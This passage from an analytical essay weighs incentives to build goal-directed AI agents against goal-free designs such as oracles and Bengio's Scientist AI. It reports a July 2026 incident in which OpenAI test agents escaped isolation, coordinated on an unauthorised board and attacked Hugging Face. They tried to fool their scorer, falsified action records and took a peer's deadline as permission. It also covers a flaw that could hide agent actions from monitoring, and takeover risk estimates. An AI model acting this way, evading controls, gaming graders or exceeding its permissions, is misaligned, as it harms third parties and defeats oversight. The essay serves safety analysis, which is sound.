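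A competitor's restraint is also hard to see. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards. In the repeated game, a developer that can't see the other's choice can't reward restraint or respond to a breach. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to carry this out.

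In a pilot review, such access allowed METR and Redwood Research to find a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

### Proposals to change the payoffs

Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and to control the pace of the most advanced development. On the same day, OpenAI proposed its own principles, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive levels of capability, and adjustable limits would apply to how intelligent AI could become relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as wanting shared standards so that cautious developers are not "at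 a competitive disadvantage". The game predicts that developers who prefer 3 each to 2 each would ask for such standards.

A private agreement to slow down might be insufficient or even illegal. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether competitors could lawfully slow down together, since competition law might treat this as a cartel. It also cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's view that a slowdown would benefit the companies financially, because each more capable model costs more to build. If he is right, regulators have some reason to be suspicious, though the agreement would still be useful if it prevented a catastrophe.

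The American government has obtained only modest commitments so far. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists deadlines that six companies accepted under a White House accord. For example, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. An auditor's fee is trivial for companies of this size, so the accord does little to directly raise the cost of building an agent. It could have a larger effect by showing each company how the others behave, if the auditors' findings reach them. To raise b in the formula, a law would have to make companies pay for the harm they cause, or stop them before they could cause it.

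National law also doesn't bind foreign rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. The strategic motive is strong enough that even an advocate of an immediate pause would not let a rival win.

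### A race for what?

Everyone in these disputes wants to avoid falling behind in capability, but the most capable AI does not have to be a unitary agent. Drexler accepts that automated research could put the leading developer far ahead of the next, and that this lead could give it a decisive strategic advantage. But in his model the lead comes from research services. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals could use those services to design weapons and plan campaigns, and its own leaders could supply the ambition. Shah also thought people might try to take over the world with services alone.

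A unitary agent would give its builder an additional strategic advantage only if it could turn the same lead into power faster or more reliably. It might do so if integrated systems coordinate better or if human leaders slow things down. Whether it would depends on the same disputed questions about performance as the commercial case, but a small difference in performance could matter much more when the winner takes everything.

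Strategic rivalry creates a clearer incentive to take people out of AI research. Suppose AI capability, by some measure, doubles every 16 weeks. A developer with an eight-week lead is then ahead by a factor of 2^(8/16), or about 1.4. If automation cuts the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead becomes a factor of 2^(8/2), or 16. As research speeds up, each week that people spend reviewing a new model sets the developer back further, so the developer has more reason to let each model start work on its successor immediately.

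This kind of loop doesn't need a single agent with a long-term plan. Each round could be a bounded job that ends with a new model. But if nobody decides whether to start the next round, the process has no set end, like the plan maker that a script keeps calling. Amodei's speed limit applies between rounds. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has started with 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for work on safety, alignment and security.

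## Could a system without goals of its own provide the same benefits?

A developer that waits 60 days between rounds of AI research gives up speed for safety. It would give up much less if it could get the same results from a system with no goals of its own. Researchers have proposed several designs meant to keep an agent's intelligence but leave out its goals. If one of them worked as well as an agent and cost the same, the agent's extra value to its builder (ΔV) would be close to zero.

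### Oracles that only answer questions

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. Bostrom discusses oracles at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). People would keep the oracle on an isolated computer, type in questions and decide what to do with the answers. The drug company could ask which of its 200 molecules is least likely to damage the liver, and its chemists would do the rest. An oracle is close to Karnofsky's tool, which displays a plan and leaves the user to carry it out.

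Bostrom worries that an oracle with a goal could pursue it through its answers, because people act on them. For example, it might recommend a laboratory procedure that would also connect it to the internet. He suggests asking several oracles with different designs the same question and comparing their answers. People could also favour questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs.

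An oracle might influence events even if its only goal was to be right. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a system trying to maximise its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable. They also describe a problem with forecasts that affect what they predict. Suppose lenders would withdraw if an oracle announced a 90% chance of the drug company going bankrupt, and the chance would then be 90%. If it announced 5%, they would stay and the chance would be 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once announced, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

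One remedy is to ask the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. That removes the oracle's influence on its own forecast, but makes the forecast less useful to a company that intends to act on it.

Bostrom's other main worry is misuse, which isolating the computer does nothing to prevent. An oracle that will answer anything gives great power to whoever controls it, including someone who asks for a weapon or a plan to seize a government.

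A chatbot without tools is the closest existing system to an oracle. It lacks the speed and convenience of a system that acts, and it doesn't avoid the problem of manipulation either. Developers usually train chatbots to give answers that people like, which encourages flattery, a mild form of manipulation.

### Choosing what an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a system that does act. His approval-directed agent predicts how highly an overseer would rate each possible next action if she considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest predicted rating:

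$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{overseer's rating of } a\right]$$

Suppose the AI managing the arthritis project could hide some of the budget in an account that only it controls. A manager whose goal was to get the tablet approved might do this as a precaution against cuts, but an approval-directed manager would not, because the overseer would rate the action very low. An approval-directed manager can still take actions that bring benefits in two years, if the overseer sees their value now. She provides all of the long-term direction, and if she changes her mind, the ratings change too.

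The design gives up good actions that the overseer can't recognise as good. She would probably have rated AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol as a mistake. Christiano proposes letting her consult AI assistants, which could also be approval-directed, so that her judgement improves along with the system she oversees. The main uncertainty in his proposal is whether her judgement can keep up with a superintelligent system.

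Another weakness is that a search for the action with the highest predicted rating also finds actions the system has overrated. Suppose every sensible action deserves a 7 and a million strange actions deserve a 1. If the system overrates one in 100,000 of the strange actions by eight points, ten of them get a 9 and outrank every sensible action. A system that imitated the overseer would be less exposed to these errors, since she would never think of most of the strange actions, but it would also be less likely to outperform her.

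The widely used method closest to approval direction is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The raters usually decide quickly, whereas Christiano's overseer deliberates. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) objects that this kind of training rewards answers for their effect on the rater, which could give the model a hidden goal of influencing people. Approval direction avoids this problem only if the overseer's ratings are hard to manipulate.

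### Aguirre's case for tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he makes a political case for tools, arguing that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power available to AI systems and place much heavier liability on developers whose systems combine all three properties.

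He argues that tools could provide most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines and faster science, and that autonomous general systems largely add the ability to replace people. He may well be right about the benefits to society, but the ability to replace people also explains why a company might not settle for a tool. If an employee costs $60,000 a year, a tool that makes her 20% more productive is worth about $12,000 a year to her employer, while a system that does her whole job is worth up to $60,000. A company selling AI can therefore charge more for the system that replaces her, even if society would be better off with the tool.

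Tools of the kind Aguirre describes already exist, but the limits he wants are not in place. General-purpose coding agents have been moving towards the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that he warns about. These three properties do not include how long a goal lasts. His restrictions would therefore cover a general, highly intelligent agent that works alone for a week and then stops, even though it has no open-ended goal.

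### How Scientist AI would work

The most detailed recent design is Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who helped develop modern neural networks. It is meant to understand the world as a scientist does, without any preference about what happens in it.

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 proposal that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and affordances, by which they mean ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, drop the goals and restrict the affordances to giving probabilities. Its world model proposes theories that could explain the data. Its inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer. If T is a theory, ℓ(T) its length in bits, D the data, and Y a possible answer to question X, then

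$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T), \qquad P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

The first formula gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. The second uses those weights to average the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories are equally short and explain the drug company's liver results equally well. One predicts a 60% chance that a new molecule is toxic, and the other predicts 2%. Scientist AI would report the average, 31%. An ordinary neural network may learn only one of the theories, and if it learned the second, it would classify a risky molecule as safe.

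The system must also learn from human writing without copying human motives, so its developers would label most text as something that somebody claimed. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, distinguishes "Newton has an apple" from a record that Newton said he had one. The truth of the claim is then one of several possible explanations for why he made it. A user can ask whether a claim is true, not just whether people would make it.

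The system's rewards in training would not depend on what happens after it answers. The 2026 paper calls this consequence invariance. The system could predict that publishing a forecast would cause a panic, but training would never make it more or less likely to give the forecast for that reason. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also wanted the system to keep no memory of earlier queries, so that it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

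This design gives up RL on real-world results, which is how developers have trained the best agents. It also gives up quick learning from experience, because the system can learn from new results only in the next training run. LawZero's public account, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true within the design, since dishonest predictions are also inaccurate, but the system could still be less useful than an agent that had used the same computing power.

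### Research without an agent, and checks on agents

The main peaceful use of Scientist AI would be research. The system proposes theories, finds an experiment that would best distinguish between them, and leaves people to run it. If both liver theories predict the same result for a test, the test tells the company nothing. If they predict opposite results, one test settles the matter. In symbols, the system looks for an experiment e with a high value of

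$$I(T; O \mid e) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_{O}\left[H(T \mid O, e)\right]$$

where O is the outcome and H measures uncertainty. For two equally likely theories, the useless test is worth 0 bits and the decisive one 1 bit.

This recovers part of the advantage that Branwen attributes to agents, because the system can help choose its own data. It can practise choosing on simulated experiments, without acting in the world. But people still have to run the real experiments, so the laboratory and its staff limit how fast the project can go. If a company used robots to run them instead, the system would become more like an agent.

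Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. Suppose an agent proposes raising the dose in a trial, and its instructions forbid harm to patients. The risk of harm is 0.1% if "harm" means death and 4% if it includes lasting injury. A company with a 1% limit would block the action because at least one reasonable interpretation puts the risk over the limit. An agent with its own reasons to raise the dose might prefer the narrower interpretation.

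The 2026 design also applies a check to the system's own answers. It compares the log-odds of harm if an answer goes out with the log-odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer when

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where p₁ is the chance of harm with the answer and p₀ the chance without it. If the chance rises from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block the answer. Users therefore lose some answers, including some harmless ones.

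Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guardrail is equally capable and costs about as much to run. A company might still want the agent because long practice at acting has made it quicker at finding good actions, but then goal-free intelligence has not fully replaced the agent.

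### A safety case without a finished system

The 2026 paper sets out a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability by

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share of a group. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

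The paper predicts that R_shell will be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger on 30 separate questions, and each underestimate has a 50% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 30 is about one in a billion. However, a single fault, such as a general tendency to underestimate slow-acting harms, could cause all 30. The theorem allows for shared faults, but then the two numbers may not be small. The paper gives reasons to think they are small, but no measurements from a working system.

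The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. It leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, and agents that people build from a predictor. Bengio and colleagues also specify what labelling human text must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method. They concede that a network could have beliefs that are never expressed in words, so nobody could inspect them.

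LawZero has published no trained Scientist AI that could test these claims. Its research page, *Recherche*, includes an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI works.

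Other evidence suggests that the system is at an early stage. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which would be essential for training core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from 10 November, still describes the system as under construction. According to TRT World, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models.

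It is uncertain whether the relevant methods would work at a larger scale. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried them only on short theories in particular fields, with neural networks much smaller than the leading ones. The proposal also says that systems with explicit world models have generally done worse where they had to learn the model, whereas in games such as Go, programmers could supply the rules.

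### When the best plan is to use the tool as an agent

Even a system successfully designed without goals might not stay that way. In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is itself one of those resources, and it may be more capable than anything else the person has. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

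The drug company might ask the tool for the cheapest way to run its trial. If employing 40 people would cost $8 million and letting the AI run everything would cost $1 million, the tool recommends letting the AI run it. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could involve copying the software into another system, or consulting the tool so often and following it so closely that it is effectively in charge.

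A commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that the tool can stop after suggesting a plan that still creates an agent. Stopping a calculation doesn't ensure that its result has little effect. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps can search only among routes, whereas a general planner can search among plans that involve its own software.

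The argument applies to tools that search for the plan with the best result, and less to a predictor that only estimates the chance that somebody else's plan will work. It also assumes that an agent would do the job better or more cheaply. If Drexler is right that services can do everything an agent could, the best plan will often be to hire services. Armstrong therefore describes how a tool could pass on an incentive to build agents, but he doesn't establish that the incentive exists.

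A person still has to accept the plan. The company could require that no AI control the project, and pay the extra $7 million. But someone who forgot to include that requirement might gladly accept the cheaper plan, even though it would put an AI in control.

### From predictor to agent in a short script

People can also turn the tool into an agent without any advice from it. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next query, and repeats. The loop supplies the memory and goal that the predictor lacks, and access to tools supplies the affordances. The plan maker and executor that Shah and Dai discussed work in much the same way.

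Programmers turned language models into goal-directed agents almost as soon as the models were good enough. In the spring of 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, they published programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted a language model for the next task and saved the results. Auto-GPT could also search the web and write files. One user created a version called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up powerful weapons and posted on Twitter, but accomplished nothing else.

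These early wrappers often repeated themselves or lost track of the job, which suggests that a good agent may need further training as well as a loop. Coding agents improved greatly once developers trained models on tasks with many steps. The need for training makes conversion harder for an amateur, but not for a large company. Better predictors may also need less of it. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish a 50-step task about 95% of the time, even if it couldn't recover from mistakes.

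A predictor that only gives probabilities would be slower to use this way than a language model, which can propose an action directly. With 20 choices at each step, the program would have to query the predictor 8,000 times to compare every sequence of three actions. A separate system could suggest a few promising sequences, and the 2026 design already includes a component that suggests hypotheses. But the extra queries would still use computing power that a trained agent might save.

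As with Shah's plan maker, the owner can change such an agent's goal by editing the script, at least until the agent's plan includes protecting the script. Being able to change the goal doesn't help when the owner has chosen a dangerous one.

Developers can also restrict access. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can limit the number of queries, refuse to let outside programs call it, or block questions that look like steps in a harmful plan. These limits inconvenience honest customers and fail if someone steals the model or the company publishes it for anyone to run. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't solve this and call for security, regulation and treaties.

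A safe predictor may even make a dangerous agent easier to build, because anyone who adds a goal to it gets the forecasting and planning ready-made. LawZero says it is also researching agentic extensions of its own predictor, with separate code to take actions and a guardrail to block risky ones. The 2025 proposal suggests that a safe superintelligent agent might be necessary to defend against a rogue one. Prediction alone probably leaves some of the demand for agents unmet, since even people who set out to avoid agents think they may need them.

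### Measuring the loss

How much demand it leaves unmet is a question for experiment. A fair test would give both designs the same tasks and the same computing budget C, and measure

$$\text{loss}(C) = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{alternative}}(C)}{V_{\text{agent}}(C)}$$

where V is the value of the finished work. The budget should include training, failed attempts and any guardrail. Otherwise, a small predictor might lose to a leading company's agent only because the company had spent 1,000 times as much.

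The following invented figures illustrate how much the arrangement matters. The computing budget is $10,000 in each row, and V is the number of research tasks completed.

| Arrangement | Computing cost per task | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed | Loss | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $100 | 100 | 60 | 0% | None |
| Agent with an equally costly guardrail on every action | $200 | 50 | 30 | 50% | None |
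| Agent with the guardrail on the riskiest tenth of its actions | $110 | 90 | 54 | 10% | None |
| Predictor whose plans people carry out | $100 | 100 | 54 | 10% | 300 hours |

The last two arrangements lose the same amount at equal computing cost, but the staff in the last row would cost another $15,000 at $50 an hour. People's time therefore needs its own column. Accidents need one too, because a guardrail that prevented none would be a waste.

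Researchers should also repeat the test with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become both safer and more accurate as computing power increases, so a 30% loss in a small system might shrink in a large one. The loss might also grow if training on real results becomes more valuable as tasks get longer.

Even a small percentage loss can be expensive. If an agent brings in $100 million a year, an alternative that earns 10% less would bring in $10 million less. If both had the same running costs, the builder would accept the alternative only if the agent's extra accident risk cost the builder at least $10 million a year.

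## How does the incentive affect the likelihood of misaligned agents?

A builder who chooses an agent over a safer design to keep $10 million a year won't necessarily get a dangerous agent. The incentive leads to harm only if the builder succeeds in making the agent, the agent pursues something that its developers and users did not intend, and it gains enough power to do serious damage. Agents could also cause harm without the incentive, because training may produce agents that nobody set out to build.

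### Carlsmith's estimates

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in a similar chain. The chain ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity by 2070, and with this amounting to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His argument has six premises, and each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. The table gives his 2021 estimates, as listed in *AI Probability Trees*.

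| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and that understand power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
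| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith described the result as highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. *AI Probability Trees* adds that he no longer fully endorses the figures in the table. Shah chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. In the Alignment Newsletter, he called these differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

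A reader quoted in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. That seems very confident for a forecast about technology that didn't exist yet. Multiplying six estimates also magnifies small errors that all go the same way. If Carlsmith had made each figure ten percentage points higher, with the last one capped at 100%, the result would have been about 13%.

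In this chain, halving the second estimate from 80% to 40% halves the final risk. The incentive would be extremely important if the 80% measured only demand, but Carlsmith's chapter on incentives also covers planning that could appear as a by-product of sophistication, whether or not anybody wanted it. The premise also includes planners that are neither unitary nor open-ended.

### How strongly does an agent have to pursue its goal?

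The agents that companies want may be less strongly goal-directed than the agents that would cause a catastrophe. Grace makes this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), arguing that "goal-directed" can mean one thing when people explain why such systems would be useful and another when they explain why the systems would be dangerous. The dangerous extreme is a system that always takes whatever action leads to the best possible future by its own standards. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards a goal without going that far, and notes that humans are pseudo-agents too.

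One of her examples is an AI that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It forecasts sales and plans strategy much as a good executive would. It doesn't invent a technology for controlling customers' brains, because its makers didn't design it for that kind of behaviour. Walmart would presumably pay a great deal for this system and have no reason to want a more extreme one.

A year earlier, Grace had argued that inconsistent preferences create some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. The two positions are compatible, because that pressure can be real without producing anything close to a dangerous agent. Her objection is a good reason not to conclude that companies will build agents that seek power just because they want agents. It is less damaging to Carlsmith's argument than to some others, because he deliberately avoids assuming that AI systems maximise anything. But his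 third and fourth premises require planners that seek power, and a mild enough pseudo-agent might not seek it.

In a later essay, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes more exactly what a dangerous agent would need. It has to make plans and act on them. It has to care about consequences far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. Seeking power also has to be its best option overall, given everything it wants. In a simplified form, the last condition is

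$$pV - I - (1-p)F > S$$

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is how much the AI values the power, I is its reluctance to do what the attempt requires, F is how much it wants to avoid failing, and S is the value of its best harmless option.

Suppose V is 10, I is 1, F is 4 and S is 3. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 2, so the AI does better by behaving well. With a 99% chance, the left side is almost 9, so the AI does better by seeking power, although its motives haven't changed. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore limited evidence of how a much stronger one would behave.

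Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that cares about consequences with no time limit. He thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile, even for a very competent agent. This is close to Drexler's view, although Carlsmith is much more worried about agents. But Carlsmith adds that some jobs require fairly long-term planning, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. He expects ordinary development to produce agents that meet his first two conditions, or come close. A weak incentive for open-ended goals therefore removes only some of the danger.

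### What if the incentive were half as likely?

The effect of the incentive depends heavily on how often agents would appear without one. If I now stands for the existence of an incentive and A for the appearance of unitary goal-directed agents, then

$$P(A) = P(A \mid I)\,P(I) + P(A \mid \text{no } I)\,\bigl(1-P(I)\bigr)$$

Suppose misaligned agents appear with a probability of 0.9 if there is an incentive and 0.3 if there isn't. If the probability of an incentive is 0.8, the probability of misaligned agents is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. If new evidence lowers the probability of an incentive to 0.4, the probability of misaligned agents falls to 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54. Halving the probability of an incentive reduces the probability of misaligned agents by only about a third, because they can still appear by accident.

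All of these numbers are invented, and the 0.3 is the hardest to estimate. The next table shows how much depends on it.

| Chance of agents without an incentive | Chance of agents if an incentive is 80% likely | Chance of agents if an incentive is 40% likely | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 39% | 47% |
| 30% | 78% | 54% | 31% |
| 60% | 84% | 72% | 14% |

Whether Drexler is right that agents offer no compelling value should matter much more to someone who thinks accidental agents are very unlikely than to someone who thinks they are likely.

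The effect on misaligned agents could be smaller still. Developers who know they are building an agent can test its goals, but they may not run such tests on a system they believe has none. Suppose 20% of deliberately built agents are misaligned and 50% of accidental ones are, and that every agent that appears when there is an incentive is deliberate. The chance of a misaligned agent is then 17.4% if an incentive is 80% likely and 16.2% if it is 40% likely, so halving the probability of an incentive lowers the risk by only 1.2 percentage points. The effect could easily be larger instead, since an accidental agent might be less capable than one a company spent billions of dollars to perfect.

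The reason the incentive is weak also matters. If it is weak only because services are cheaper, developers may never check whether any of the services are agents. If a law punishes anyone who releases an agent, developers have a reason to check, and the 0.3 should fall as well.

### Agents that nobody set out to build

Developers can create an agent by accident if training produces a system that does its own optimising, which *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* calls mesa-optimisation. On a narrow task, a network may score well enough in training with a large collection of habits. On varied tasks, a network that has learned a general way to search for good plans may score better, just as the tic-tac-toe program that searched ahead coped with a change in the rules. Training may then favour the searching network even if its developers did not intend to build an agent.

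A network that searches for good plans needs some standard of what is good, and training tests that standard only through the network's behaviour. Suppose the drug company trains its trial-planning service on regulators' decisions. The service might learn to look for trials that are safe and informative, or for trials that regulators approve. If regulators notice every fault in the training examples, both standards lead to the same score. But when the service finds a plan with a flaw that no regulator would notice, the two standards rate it differently.

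That service would be misaligned, but its goal would still end with each plan. An accidental goal could also last much longer than anyone intended. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose developers only wanted harmless answers, but which learns to avoid harm and takes this to include harm in the distant future. He also thinks agency could in principle arise in a model trained only to predict text.

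The other route is convergent rationality, in which capability alone turns a system into an agent. The AI researcher David Krueger named the idea. Cottier and Shah consider it an important and common assumption, but say it isn't well developed and that people are confused about what kind of claim it is.

The apparent link between capability and goal-directedness might be a theoretical fact about capable systems. In that case, weak demand for agents would offer little protection, because even a service would become an agent once it was capable enough. The link might instead arise because people find it convenient to describe any clever system as if it wanted something, and that description wouldn't make the system dangerous. Or it might be an effect of the incentive itself, if systems become more rational only because developers keep improving the ones that get results. Raising both the 0.8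 and the 0.3 for that reason would count the same pressure twice.

### What happened at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides the most detailed evidence so far of agents acting together in ways nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had its own bounded task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. But many of them got around the controls, began to communicate, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

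In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

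Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer for their tests worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a shortcut to the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject an answer unless they had obtained it in the intended way. Early accounts had suggested that the agents were after the answers themselves, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets.

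Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver. Both reports agree that the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the agents obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their results.

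These findings about motives are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to do much of the reading. These reading agents made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The researchers did not have time to check the classification of motives closely.

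### Why bounded tasks didn't keep the agents within bounds

A bounded task doesn't limit an agent that can't finish it, because the limit depends on the agent stopping when it is done. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them were impossible to complete as intended. An agent that rarely gives up will keep working on an impossible task until its budget runs out, and some of these agents had budgets that lasted for days.

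Wijk and colleagues also found a broader interest in shared infrastructure or access credentials in 66 of the 100 agents whose motives they classified. These are instrumental subgoals, meaning they are useful for many purposes, and they appeared in agents whose assignments were technical exercises. This supports Soares's argument that a system that is good at getting around obstacles will treat restrictions as obstacles too.

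The investigators' findings about cooperation are harder to fit into the usual picture of a selfish agent. Agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Agents sometimes pressured one another to do this.

Cooperation of this kind weakens the protection that a short task provides. In the earlier investment example, an agent spent k hours to make the rest of its work faster by a fraction g. If it shares the benefit with N agents in total and cares equally about all their work, the investment pays off only if the task's length T satisfies

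$$T > k\left(1 + \frac{1}{Ng}\right)$$

With the earlier figures of one hour and 10%, the threshold falls from 11 hours for a single agent to about 61 minutes for 700 agents. A company that gave each agent a two-hour job would therefore remove the motive for gathering resources only if the agents ignored each other.

Projects could also outlast the agents that started them, so a time limit on each agent doesn't limit a project if the notes survive. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then assigned work to many others. The attack lost momentum on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time for reasons the investigators could not determine. But a later group of agents found the board and adopted some of its methods of coordination.

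### One system, or a crowd?

The 700 agents had become something like a single system, in the sense that they shared information and a common plan, although nobody had decided to build one. But the system was poorly coordinated, since agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to stop. OpenAI says the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", which counts against the idea that capable systems naturally combine into one efficient agent.

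The agents also checked each other less than one might hope. In one case, an agent paused because it recognised that it had no permission to attack a real company. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and an agent reviewing a proposal to contact a real person rejected it. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that ethical doubts very rarely limited what the agents did.

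The incident is reasonably good evidence that training can produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody wanted. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment and severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It believes the communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. The agents also reasoned explicitly about how to fool the scorer, so their behaviour was more than habit.

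The incident is much weaker evidence for a hidden long-term goal, because the agents' main projects stayed connected to passing a test. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A long-term goal would presumably not depend so much on the setting, though a cunning agent might hide one. The agents in the incident weren't hiding much from people. When they falsified records of their actions, the reasoning that investigators saw was about deceiving the scorer.

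People who have studied the incident disagree about how alarming it is. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She worries that another change that size could lead agents to maintain a secret, lasting presence inside an AI company and recruit newer models. A commenter suggests a simpler reading, in which the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communication and concealment helped.

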